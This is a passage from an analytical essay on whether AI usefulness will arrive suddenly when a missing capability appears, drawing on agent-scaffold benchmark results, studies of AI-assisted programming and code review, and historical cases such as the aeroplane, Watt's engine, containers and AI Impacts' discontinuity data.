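Fox and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. Their baseline was an ordinary coding agent that could run programs and save any notes it liked. They then added a file in which the scaffold recorded every action and its result, and told the agent to search it with code. Across three models, this log raised scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 15.7 to 21.0 points. In NetHack, a long dungeon game, the agent kept its log between attempts and scored up to 2.2 times as much as the baseline.

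The baseline agent could already write notes, and often did, but it lacked a record that didn't depend on guessing what would matter later. The maintenance agent had the same problem when it noted the batch size but not the reason for it. Once the agents had the full log, tools for writing notes added little.

Elaborate scaffolds did not do much better than this simple one. With GPT-5.5, a system with a 600-line prompt and two helper agents scored 45.1%. PRO-LONG scored 41.2% with a prompt of about 30 lines and used 5.8 times fewer tokens. With Claude Opus 4.6, PRO-LONG beat Arcgentica, which uses a team of subagents, by three points.

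The largest reported gain comes from NVIDIA, which says its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The 30% comes from a run under different conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the scaffold. There's An AI For That, a site that collects published scores, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone at 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test of abstract puzzles. In 2025, a scaffold by the start-up Poetiq had the same model propose, check and revise answers, and reached 54% at a much higher cost per puzzle.

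Some scaffolds supply their builders' understanding of a task along with tools and storage. In early tests of ARC-AGI-3, the same model in the same harness scored 97% on one game and 0% on another. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The distinction also matters for the missing-piece argument, because a scaffold that works for one game, or one firm's invoices, fills the gap only for that task, and someone has to build another for the next. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tests whether agents can avoid this by revising their own notes, skills and tools as they play, and reports clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3.

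### Smoother progress, or more sudden

Partial scaffolds smooth progress by giving people some of the value early. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, but 41.2% on the public games with PRO-LONG. Claude Fable 5, with PRO-LONG and a larger allowance of moves, reached 97.4% when Fox and colleagues took the better of two runs on each game. That was in July, two months before Astra's release. Anyone who followed only the official results for OpenAI's models saw 0.4%, then 7.8%, then 62.7%, and could reasonably have called the last step a jump. Someone who was willing to build scaffolds had most of the ability sooner. (The two series use different sets of games and different limits on moves, so the comparison is loose.)

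Scaffolds can also make progress more abrupt if they are ready before the models are. In spring 2023, programs such as AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop, let it write its own task list, and gave it web search and files for notes. They got a lot of attention, but they often repeated themselves or lost track of the goal, and few people relied on them for real work. The coding agents that became popular in 2025, such as Claude Code and Codex, run much the same loop.

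The later loops didn't need to be more sophisticated. Mini SWE Agent, which Fox and colleagues used with the model Kimi K3, has about 200 lines of code and a single tool, a command line. This suggests that by 2023 developers already had most of the system and needed a better model. As the arithmetic of fifty-step tasks showed, a modest improvement in reliability per step can turn a loop that nearly always fails into one that usually works. On this account, the last part to arrive was general reliability, which isn't one of the usual candidates for the missing piece.

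The comparison is imperfect, though. Developers had trained the newer models to use tools in loops like these, so the scaffold and the model improved together. Programming also suits scaffolds unusually well, since tests catch many errors. And several generations of models came between AutoGPT and the successful coding agents, and each generation made the loop work somewhat better.

The ARC-AGI-3 results show little sign of the sharpening effect. If a scaffold were useless below some level of ability, stronger models should gain far more from it, but PRO-LONG added between 15.7 and 21.0 points to each of the three models. However, all three could already write code well, and a weaker model that couldn't write a working search would presumably have gained nothing from a log of 100,000 lines. OpenAI's context settings also didn't obviously change the gap between its models. From GPT-5.6 Sol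 to Astra, both at maximum effort, the score rose by about 55 points in the official harness and by about 60 with the settings on, although the second comparison mixes public and private games and Astra was near the maximum score.

Even a very large gain on one test can leave general usefulness almost unchanged. TNW reports that Astra at first scored the same as its predecessor on a broad index of abilities from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

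### Connecting a scaffold to real work

Unlike an office, ARC-AGI-3 gives every agent the same few controls and reports every result as text. Before the assistant can handle the firm's correspondence, someone has to connect it to the billing system, decide which accounts it may open, and write the check that compares letters with the price list. They also have to update all of this when the firm changes its software. If the price list leaves out discounts that the sales staff agree by telephone, the check will reject letters that state those discounts correctly.

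Small technical choices can also be expensive. In Lencevicius's experiment, dropping old turns reduced the number of tokens but made each episode cost about three to four times as much. This happened because model companies charge less for text that exactly repeats the previous request, and dropping turns breaks the match.

These costs affect how suddenly a better model brings benefits. A firm that has already connected a not-quite-good-enough assistant can switch to the new model and benefit within days. A firm that waited for the better model still has to connect it to the billing system. Because firms will finish that work at different times, the total gain would be fairly smooth, as in the model by Demirer and colleagues, unless many firms had built their scaffolds in advance, paying for the work while the assistant was still too unreliable to use.

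## Can people and redesigned work fill the gaps first?

Firms do not have to wait for software to supply a missing skill, because they already employ people who have it. This is the main objection to a jump. Christiano relies on it, and it came up again in 2021 in written discussions involving him, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. If a piece of work consists of 100 tasks and AI can do five, people do the other 95. When AI can do 15, people do 85. The work speeds up as people's share shrinks, and by the time AI can do the last task, people contribute so little that replacing them hardly changes anything.

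The objection is aimed at the fourth premise of the missing-piece argument, that nothing else does the missing skill's job until it arrives.

### From 100 minutes to none

Whether the last step is small depends on what one measures. Suppose settling an insurance claim takes a person 100 minutes. As AI improves, the person's part falls to 50 minutes, then 10, then 2, and finally zero. The person's time costs \$1 a minute, and the computer's part always takes 5 minutes and costs \$5. Claims that need a person also wait four hours for someone to be free.

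| Person's minutes per claim | Cost per claim | Claims one person can handle in an eight-hour day | Minutes from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | \$105 | 4.8 | 345 |
| 50 | \$55 | 9.6 | 295 |
| 10 | \$15 | 48 | 255 |
| 2 | \$7 | 240 | 247 |
| 0 | \$5 | no limit | 5 |

On cost, the objection is right. Automation eventually saves \$100 a claim, and only \$2 of that comes from the last step.

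The last step matters more if suitable people are scarce. Ten claims handlers can settle 2,400 claims a day when each claim needs two minutes, so an insurer that receives 500 a day doesn't need more capacity. But if demand far exceeded 2,400 a day, as it might for testing possible drugs, output would be stuck at that level until each task needed less human time. After the last step, only the supply of computers would limit output.

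Waiting for the person makes the biggest difference. Cutting the person's part from 100 minutes to 2 shortens the whole process by only 28%, while removing the last 2 minutes also eliminates the wait and makes the process 49 times as fast. A project with twenty such decisions in a row would go from about 82 working hours to less than two.

This assumes that every claim needs a person for two minutes. If AI could settle 49 out of 50 claims alone, and a person spent 100 minutes on the fiftieth, the average would still be two minutes of human time. But the average claim would take only about 12 minutes from start to finish, and full automation would only cut that to 5 minutes. For this to work, the AI would have to recognise the claims it couldn't handle.

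Self-driving cars may be going this way. According to the blog post *full automation is a slippery metric*, even the most advanced ones have remote human monitors, who at first might have to intervene every few miles but will probably do so less and less often. One person might eventually oversee every car on the road. That would technically fall short of full automation, but replacing that person would barely change anyone's journey.

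### Weaker versions that don't matter

Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker version of a technology usually comes first, but denies that it has to matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, it was almost critical, but that didn't make it almost as useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. AlphaFold 2 was the first version of DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes that was good enough to start replacing other methods.

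These examples are good evidence that a nearly finished machine can be almost useless. They are weaker evidence that people can't fill the gaps in an AI's skills, because nobody could supply by hand what these machines lacked, such as lift for an aeroplane. By contrast, a clerk can correct a wrong price in a letter that an AI has drafted.

AI Impacts concedes that people can't always fill the gap, using its example of the fast computer that cannot drive safely. It also accepts that people and machines sharing a task are usually less efficient than a more integrated system would be. But it doubts that machines overtake people at any single point. People vary widely in skill, so a machine overtakes some of them before others, and how it compares with any one person differs from task to task.

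Another of Yudkowsky's examples fits the last column of the table. He argued in 2021 that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so designing one in an hour would help very little. He expects bureaucracy to keep limiting the gains until some AI can bypass it, which is one reason he thinks AI could become extremely powerful before it has much effect on economic output.

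In that case people do slow down a fast AI, but the AI's missing skill may not be the reason. A regulator that requires human trials and a human signature will keep requiring them after the AI has learned to judge a vaccine well. The gain would then come when the rules changed, possibly long after the AI acquired the skill.

### Programmers with more code than they can check

Programming offers the best field evidence on how people fill gaps, because programmers' tools record who wrote each change and who checked it.

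In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by counting *pull requests*, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the monthly average per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

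Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and their output rose gradually with use, to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and twice after nine. Part of this increase came from a general upward trend at the company. After allowing for everything that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46, though some of their other methods gave a much smaller figure. The developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

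Three important AI models came out during the study, but the researchers couldn't distinguish a step after any of them from the general rise. When they tested for the effect of an imaginary release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

Code review did not keep up with code writing. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

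So people filled the gap for a while, became the bottleneck, and then handed part of the work to AI reviewers. It's not clear whether the AI reviewers did the job properly or the company accepted less checking. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code is becoming harder to maintain, as it did when agents repeatedly extended their own programs in *SlopCodeBench*.

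Open-source volunteers seem to check AI-assisted work even less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. When no AI was involved, people with little ownership waited longer than core members.

### From code to finished software

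The company's target measured work only up to pull requests, which customers never see. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked work through to published releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work unattended. Developers who adopted all of them wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more *commits*, which are saved batches of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

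Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which software passes through a series of layers. At each layer, people combine what comes up from the layer below with their own effort, for example by checking it. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one layer by $A$ while people put the same effort as before into the next. The next layer's output then grows by a factor of

$$G = \left(\theta A^{\rho} + 1 - \theta\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

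where $\theta$ is the percentage by which the next layer's output rises when the layer below produces 1% more. The elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ comes out at 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. If $\theta$ is a half, to take an illustrative value, doubling the amount of code raises the next layer's output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the premise that skills are strong complements. It also complicates the objection that people can fill the gaps AI leaves. The model implies that once code is plentiful, doubling what people can review and release would nearly double output, so AI that took over those stages could bring a large gain even though people do them now. The formula exaggerates the problem, because it holds people's effort fixed at every later stage. Developers who spend less time writing code can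 spend more time checking it, like the clerk in Gans and Goldfarb's model who puts the whole day into one task.

Another bottleneck may also come after release. The number of new apps has risen in most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which.

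AI companies have handed a good deal of their work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. Even so, people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI counted interventions but not the minutes they took, so people may have done almost none of the work on these tasks or a large part of it. Either way, somebody had to be available. If an agent gets stuck at midnight and has to wait until morning for one sentence of advice, an advance that made the advice unnecessary would save hours. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with failing experiments, but attendance has fallen as agents have become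 good at troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them.

High-level planning still accounts for very little of what the agents produce. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks. It expects the supply of computing power to be another limit.

### Changing the work to suit the machine

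A firm can also rearrange the work so that AI no longer needs the skill it lacks. An insurer might split claims handling, giving AI the routine claims and people the disputed ones. It might standardise its inputs by having customers fill in a form instead of writing a letter. Or it might narrow the setting and use AI only on claims for cracked windscreens, where few surprises are possible.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, another developer used to look at nearly every pull request. By the end of the study, AI reviewers looked at most of them, and the company had begun to approve some automatically, which reduced the wait for many changes. In terms of the insurance example, the company moved from needing a person briefly on every job towards needing one on only some jobs. Developers also learn about each other's code by reviewing it, so automatic approvals may later leave them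 knowing less about it.

The setting seems to matter too. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in the parts of the company's code that dated from 2022 or later, but by only 12% in the older parts, a gain not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer code also used more modern technology, so He and colleagues could not tell whether its age made the difference. Either way, the same AI helped much more in some settings than in others, and a company can change the setting without waiting for a better model.

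Redesign doesn't always work. Tesla tried to automate as much of the production of its Model 3 car as possible, and after months of trouble hired thousands of workers to catch up with demand. Elon Musk concluded that "humans are underrated" and called the excessive automation his mistake.

Redesign can also make gains arrive later and more suddenly. Gwern.net's *‘tech economics’ directory* describes companies as so built around people that they must be redesigned before they can exploit automation, much as factories had to be rearranged around electric motors. Until then, improvements in the technology have little effect, and a crisis that forces companies to change can abruptly increase the use of technology that has existed for years. The software company changed its reviewing as the queue grew, without such a crisis, and the effects spread over many months.

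The economics working paper *Workflows and Automation* gives another reason why the last steps of automation might add more than the first. In its model, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a closely related group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because workers no longer need the practice and the firm can use the automation fully. In code review, for example, developers who no longer write code will probably get worse at spotting mistakes in it, so the longer they only review, the less able they may be to fill the gap.

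### Human-computer chess teams

Chess shows what can happen to a workaround once machines gain the skill that people had been supplying. In 1998, the champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent could both consult a computer. The computer was meant to catch tactical errors while the person supplied the long-range judgement that programs lacked. In 2005, two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computer help. Kasparov credited their better method of working with the programs.

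The programs kept improving, and over roughly the next decade the human contribution shrank to very little, although it's hard to say exactly when. A person who overrules a leading program today is usually wrong. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers, nearly all games at the highest level are now drawn.

The quality of play did not jump when people stopped being useful. A sensible team could always play the program's move, so it was never much weaker than the program alone, and by the time the person had nothing to add, the team and the program were equally strong. But removing the person made play much faster and allowed far more games. A team might spend several minutes on one move, while a program can finish a whole game in seconds. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing tens of millions of games against itself, which would have been impossible with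 a person approving each move.

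## Have past technologies been unlocked by one missing component?

Older technologies also had parts that held the rest back. In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes called such a part a *reverse salient*, a military term for a stretch of the front that has fallen behind the rest. His main example was Thomas Edison's electricity supply. Edison had working lamps and generators, but his system used direct current at low voltage, and the copper needed to carry it more than a mile or so cost too much. He eased the problem by adding a third wire, which reduced the total amount of copper, and other inventors later solved it with alternating current.

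Every system has a bottleneck, but people may be content with what the system already produces. Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a part that has to improve before the system can do what people want from it. TU Delft's *TDSI L3 Systems Approach* (2010), a set of lecture slides, states as a general rule that a system's capacity for innovation goes towards its reverse salient. Engineers can see where an improvement would help most, and they tend to sell partial fixes, like Edison's third wire, along the way. The lagging part therefore catches up sooner, and the other parts have less time to get further ahead. According to the slides, however, a reverse salient can be "slumbering", and people may disagree about what it is. The lag could then last much longer.

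In December 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick applied the idea to AI in *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing. Language models had been able to summarise a book for over a year, but they made dull slides because they had to build them by writing code. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro then became good enough to draw each slide as a picture. Mollick expects more such "lurches", with little warning, as AI companies work on whatever is holding their systems back. His example illustrates a lagging part well, but it is less clear that the change was sudden. Image generators had been improving for years, and language models could already make slides, though dull ones.

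### The aeroplane, the steam engine and the light bulb

By 1900, would-be aviators had wings that could lift a person and engines that were nearly light enough. Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides in Germany before a crash killed him in 1896. That year Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile. Neither had a good way to control an aircraft with a person in it. Lilienthal steered by swinging his legs. Wilbur and Orville Wright worked on control first, and by late 1902 a pilot could balance and turn their glider using its twisting wings and movable rudder. They added an engine and propellers and flew on 17 December 1903.

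Langley's failure suggests that more power could not make up for a lack of control. His full-size aircraft had a 52-horsepower engine, while the Wrights' engine weighed about as much and produced 12 horsepower. Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Control was the most important missing component, but not the only one. A weak frame and a bad launching system also contributed to Langley's crashes, and the Wrights had to correct the published figures on lift and design their own propellers.

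Once the Wrights had a machine that flew, they improved it quickly. Their longest flight on the first day covered 852 feet, and in October 1905 they flew 24 miles, about 150 times as far.

James Watt's *separate condenser* is probably the purest case of a single added part. In Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, cold water condensed the steam inside the main cylinder, so steam had to reheat the cylinder on every stroke. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a second vessel, which let the cylinder stay hot. His engine didn't start work in a customer's mine until 1776, partly for lack of money and partly because nobody could make a large cylinder round enough to hold the steam. Watt therefore also needed John Wilkinson's new machine for boring cannon, which solved the cylinder problem.

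By the usual estimates, early Newcomen engines burned about 45 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, and Watt's burned about 9. But while Watt was looking for money, the engineer John Smeaton had refined Newcomen's design through testing until it needed only about 18. Watt's new component therefore made the engine about five times as efficient as early Newcomen engines, but only twice as efficient as the best existing one. At the average pace since 1712, another halving of coal use would have taken about 45 years, which would make Watt's improvement a substantial discontinuity. But Smeaton had gained nearly as much from a few years of experiments, so the jump looks much smaller against the recent trend.

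The electric light bulb needed a good vacuum to work well. Joseph Swan, an English chemist, was making lamps with glowing carbon strips by 1860, but the air left in the glass soon destroyed them. Hermann Sprengel invented a much better pump in 1865. For about a decade it remained mainly a tool for chemists and physicists, until William Crookes's vacuum experiments made it better known. By 1879, Swan and Edison both had working lamps. Their success at almost the same time suggests that earlier attempts had lacked the pump. Edison's carbonised thread glowed for about 14 hours in October 1879, and within roughly a year he had bamboo filaments that he said lasted 1,200 hours.

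The pump also shows that a missing piece can exist for years before anyone who needs it starts using it. The delay then depends on who talks to whom, which a technical forecast of when the part will be invented would not account for.

### Containers and electric factories

In the next two cases, the hardware was ready early, but agreement or a new way of working was missing. In April 1956, the American haulier Malcom McLean sent 58 aluminium containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. Marc Levinson's history *The Box* (2006) puts the cost of loading on this first voyage at about 16 cents a ton, less than a thirtieth of the \$5.83 for loose cargo on an ordinary ship.

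But a container saves little if the port at the other end can't lift it or the local lorries can't carry it. Shipping lines used boxes of different lengths with different corner fittings, and few ports had suitable cranes. International committees did not settle the main standards until the second half of the 1960s. By a common estimate, dockers loaded 1.7 tonnes an hour in 1965, and a container crew loaded 30 tonnes an hour five years later. Hughes (1991) argues in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that directing technical change also requires mastering its social, political and economic sides. Containers are a good example, because the last part to arrive was largely a set of agreements.

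Electric motors took longer to transform factories. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the engine and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building with no shafts to support. Since this usually required a new factory, many waited until the old one wore out.

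Output for a given amount of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year in the first two decades of the twentieth century and by about 5% a year in the 1920s. David found that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration. If the redesigned factory was the missing piece, its effect was large but took a decade of rebuilding to appear.

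### Use rose more slowly than performance

In all five cases, some measure of performance improved greatly within a few years of a working version. Use followed over decades.

| Technology | First working version | Early use | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 1903 | First sale to the US Army, 1909 | About 1.2 million American airline passengers, 1938 |
| Watt's steam engine | 1776 | British steam power of all kinds: about 35,000 horsepower, 1800 | About 160,000 horsepower, 1830 |
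| Edison's lamp | 1879 | 3% of American homes had electric light, 1899 | 68% had electricity, 1930 |
| Shipping container | 1956 | About 1% of countries had a container port, 1966 | Nearly 90%, 1983 |
| Electric motor in American factories | 1880s | Under 5% of factory power, 1899 | Just over half, 1919 |

Cost explains part of the delay. Fewer than a quarter of the roughly 2,200 steam engines built in Britain in the eighteenth century came from Watt's firm, even though his design used much less coal. Coal was nearly free at the pithead, and the firm charged customers a third of what they saved on fuel, so a Newcomen engine suited many mine owners. Electric light needed power stations and wiring, and early customers paid about as much for it as for gas.

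AI should spread faster than these machines did, because a developer can give a new model to its existing customers within days, without first laying cables or building a port. The table is therefore a poor guide to how many years AI would take. The factory case is the most relevant, because firms would still have to reorganise their work around whatever the new skill made possible.

### Thirty-eight trends

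Five well-known cases cannot show how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measured 38 trends, from the speed of guns to the price of books. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching online for abrupt graphs, and offering rewards (\$50 to \$500, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*). They then looked for measures with usable data. The researchers warn that jumps are probably much more common in their sample than in technology generally, because they went looking for jumps.

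Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. In 12 trends, or 32%, a jump of more than a century also clearly broke from any reasonable reading of the earlier trend. AI Impacts treats 32% as a loose upper limit on how often other technologies would show such a jump at some point in their history. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of such a jump, or about 1% per decade. The average covers many ancient centuries with poor data, and most of the jumps came after 1800, so the modern rate is presumably higher.

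How often large jumps occurred depended heavily on what was measured. Of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of some product, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, 11 had a jump of more than a century. There were no jumps that large in the six trends that tracked roughly what the product was for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Six is a small number, but these trends come closer than a ship's size does to measuring overall usefulness, which is where the missing-piece argument predicts a jump.

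The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, putting it around 400 years ahead of the usual extrapolation from past trends. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted it to carry enough coal to reach the Far East without refuelling, which was arguably the ability that long-distance steamships lacked. But the route never had enough traffic to fill the ship's holds, and the owners lost money on it for years before selling it.

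AI Impacts' method could miss the kind of jump the argument predicts, because it subtracts the years that passed from the years of progress gained. If a missing part stopped all progress for a century, and its arrival then brought exactly a century's worth at once, the measured discontinuity would be zero. The method therefore detects a missing piece only if its arrival takes the technology above its old trend.

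### Half an ocean is worth nothing

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that produced the largest clear jumps. She doesn't sort them by whether a last component was responsible, but her descriptions allow a rough sorting. The Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, seem to have been exceptional mainly because someone wanted to build something very large. The George Washington Bridge relied on a new theory of bridge design. Nuclear weapons and a new superconductor used physical effects or materials that earlier explosives and superconductors hadn't, which is closer to a secret sauce than to a missing piece.

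The other four events fit the missing-piece pattern better, and all concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They are the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight in 1919, and the first intercontinental missile in 1957.

Telegraphs already worked on both sides of the Atlantic in 1858, so the first transatlantic cable was in effect the missing link between them. Before it, a message took more than a week by ship. The cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, and it failed within about a month. For short messages, the gain in speed was equivalent to over 2,000 years of progress, but a ship would still have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

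The missing quality in early aeroplanes was the range to cross the Atlantic. The Wrights' first aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners averaged in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then their speed had quadrupled. The first crossing averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and that speed was 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military load could cross.

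The jump was large because planes gained the range to cross so late. If speed had grown at a constant rate and planes had gained that range in 1911, halfway through the wait, the first crossing would have been at about 60 miles an hour, twice as fast as a ship. When engineers fix a reverse salient sooner, the jump that follows is smaller.

With missiles, the required range fixed the speed. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can go far only if it starts fast. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees to cover a distance $R$ has an average speed over the ground of

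$$v = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 1,600 miles, which gives a speed of about 7,000 knots. The record when the missile appeared was 288 knots. A missile with half the range could have been almost as advanced, but it would have counted for nothing in this trend. Grace points out that somebody who was watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump in advance. The same is true of any missing piece whose progress people can measure separately, even if the measure of overall success stays flat.

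In all four cases, people get nothing from doing part of the job. For example, a cable that stops in the middle of the ocean can't carry messages to New York. The AI Impacts example of the boat and the island has the same kind of threshold. Few of the jobs people want AI to do have one, and an assistant that gets through half of the correspondence has usually saved somebody some work.

### Famous inventions and forgotten parts

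Stories about a final missing part are easy to find because people like to remember a long development as one invention. American cotton production was already rising very fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which supposedly transformed the industry, and people went on using other methods for at least sixty years afterward. AI Impacts estimates that Whitney's gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker, but the data are poor, and two obscure gins from earlier in the century may have been much larger jumps.

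Penicillin is a similar case, because the fastest fall in American syphilis deaths began slightly before it was in wide use. An earlier drug was unpleasant to take but effective enough to be nicknamed the "magic bullet". After the printing press, the number of books doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, but Grace found no clear jump in output.

The opposite error is harder to correct because historians have less reason to write about components that made little difference. For every pump or condenser that made the rest of a machine useful, there may have been several parts that engineers thought were essential but that changed little when they arrived. The *Great Eastern* is still famous because it was so big, but a modest improvement in ships' boilers that failed to increase trade would not be. Any collection of cases like the five above therefore makes last components look more powerful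 than they are.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* attempted a fairer sample of 50 technologies and classified 12 of them (24%) as having had a big jump at some point. Closer study would probably reject some of these. If only a third held up, the figure would be 8%, well below the 32% that AI Impacts found. The 24% and 8% figures are both uncertain because the classifications came from reading short histories.

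Even a random sample of technologies would show only how often jumps happen, while the missing-piece argument depends on how often a jump happens when a lagging part arrives. Measuring that would mean listing the parts that engineers at the time said were holding a technology back, including the ones now forgotten, and checking what happened when each was fixed. No systematic study of this kind seems to exist.

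### Do first versions jump more?

Someone who expects a jump in AI could reply that most of these trends cover mature products. If jumps are more likely when a new kind of machine first works, averages over a technology's whole history would understate the chance of a jump when AI first becomes able to do a whole job.

Aircraft speed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, a 19-year jump in 1956. The very large jumps came when one kind of technology replaced another, as when cables overtook ships or nuclear weapons replaced chemical explosives. The AI Impacts method cannot assess a measure's first two data points, so it would miss some early jumps. AI Impacts replies that if a new machine started at a high level on something important, people would usually have been pursuing the same goal by other means, and the jump would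 appear in that older trend. The 1919 transatlantic flight, for example, appeared as a jump in crossing speeds because ships had been setting records for decades.

But the first version of a technology that improves sharply on one measure is usually poor on the others. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, finds that first versions almost always have very little practical value. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save its first patient. He suggests that engineers reach a milestone by sacrificing everything else. The airmen who crossed the Atlantic in 1919 flew a bomber converted to carry fuel, and they crash-landed in Ireland. Regular transatlantic passenger flights by aeroplane didn't begin until 1939.

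Progress tends to speed up after a first version appears. The brightness of the most intense artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, that brightness doubled about every six months for more than fifteen years. Surgeons used a laser on an eye within 18 months of the invention. In Grace's data, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a missing piece might matter more for how fast later versions improve than for what the first version can do.

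Korzekwa put the chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50%. When a commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that he had drawn his cases largely from candidates for discontinuities, he agreed that this was basically right. Another commenter thought the steam engine was his best example, since the devices before Newcomen's were nearly useless and Newcomen's own was good only for pumping water out of coal mines.

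The clearest exception is the atomic bomb, whose first versions were devastating. A third objection in the comments was that physics alone explains this, because splitting atoms releases about a million times as much energy per unit of mass as chemical explosives do. Korzekwa answered that the laser had at least as great a physical advantage over other light sources, yet the first one was not very useful. He thinks the difference was the cost of trying again. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb cost roughly a billion dollars, so its designers had to solve the practical problems before using it, whereas anyone with a poor laser could cheaply build a better one.

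Training a large AI model is expensive enough that developers want it to be useful the first time, but they can test a new kind of memory or learning cheaply on small models. The first version of the missing skill would also join a system whose other skills people had been refining for years, which was not true of the Wrights' aircraft in 1903. A closer comparison is the bomber of 1919, a mature machine that had just gained the one quality it lacked. It was much faster than the ocean liners, but it could carry only two men and hardly anything else.

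## What followed when earlier missing ingredients arrived?

Researchers have claimed in print that machines lacked common sense, planning, step-by-step reasoning or the ability to adapt to new puzzles, and several proposed tests. AI systems have since passed many of these tests, so we can look at what else changed when they did. The cases below over-represent abilities that can be tested and that AI systems have largely gained, so they can't show how often such claims turn out to be right.

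### Common sense

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on pairs of sentences like these, known as Winograd schemas. He thought a machine would need common-sense knowledge to choose correctly, because the two sentences are otherwise identical. Guessing gives a score of about 50%. The best entry in a 2016 contest scored 58%, and by 2019 several language models were scoring around 90%.

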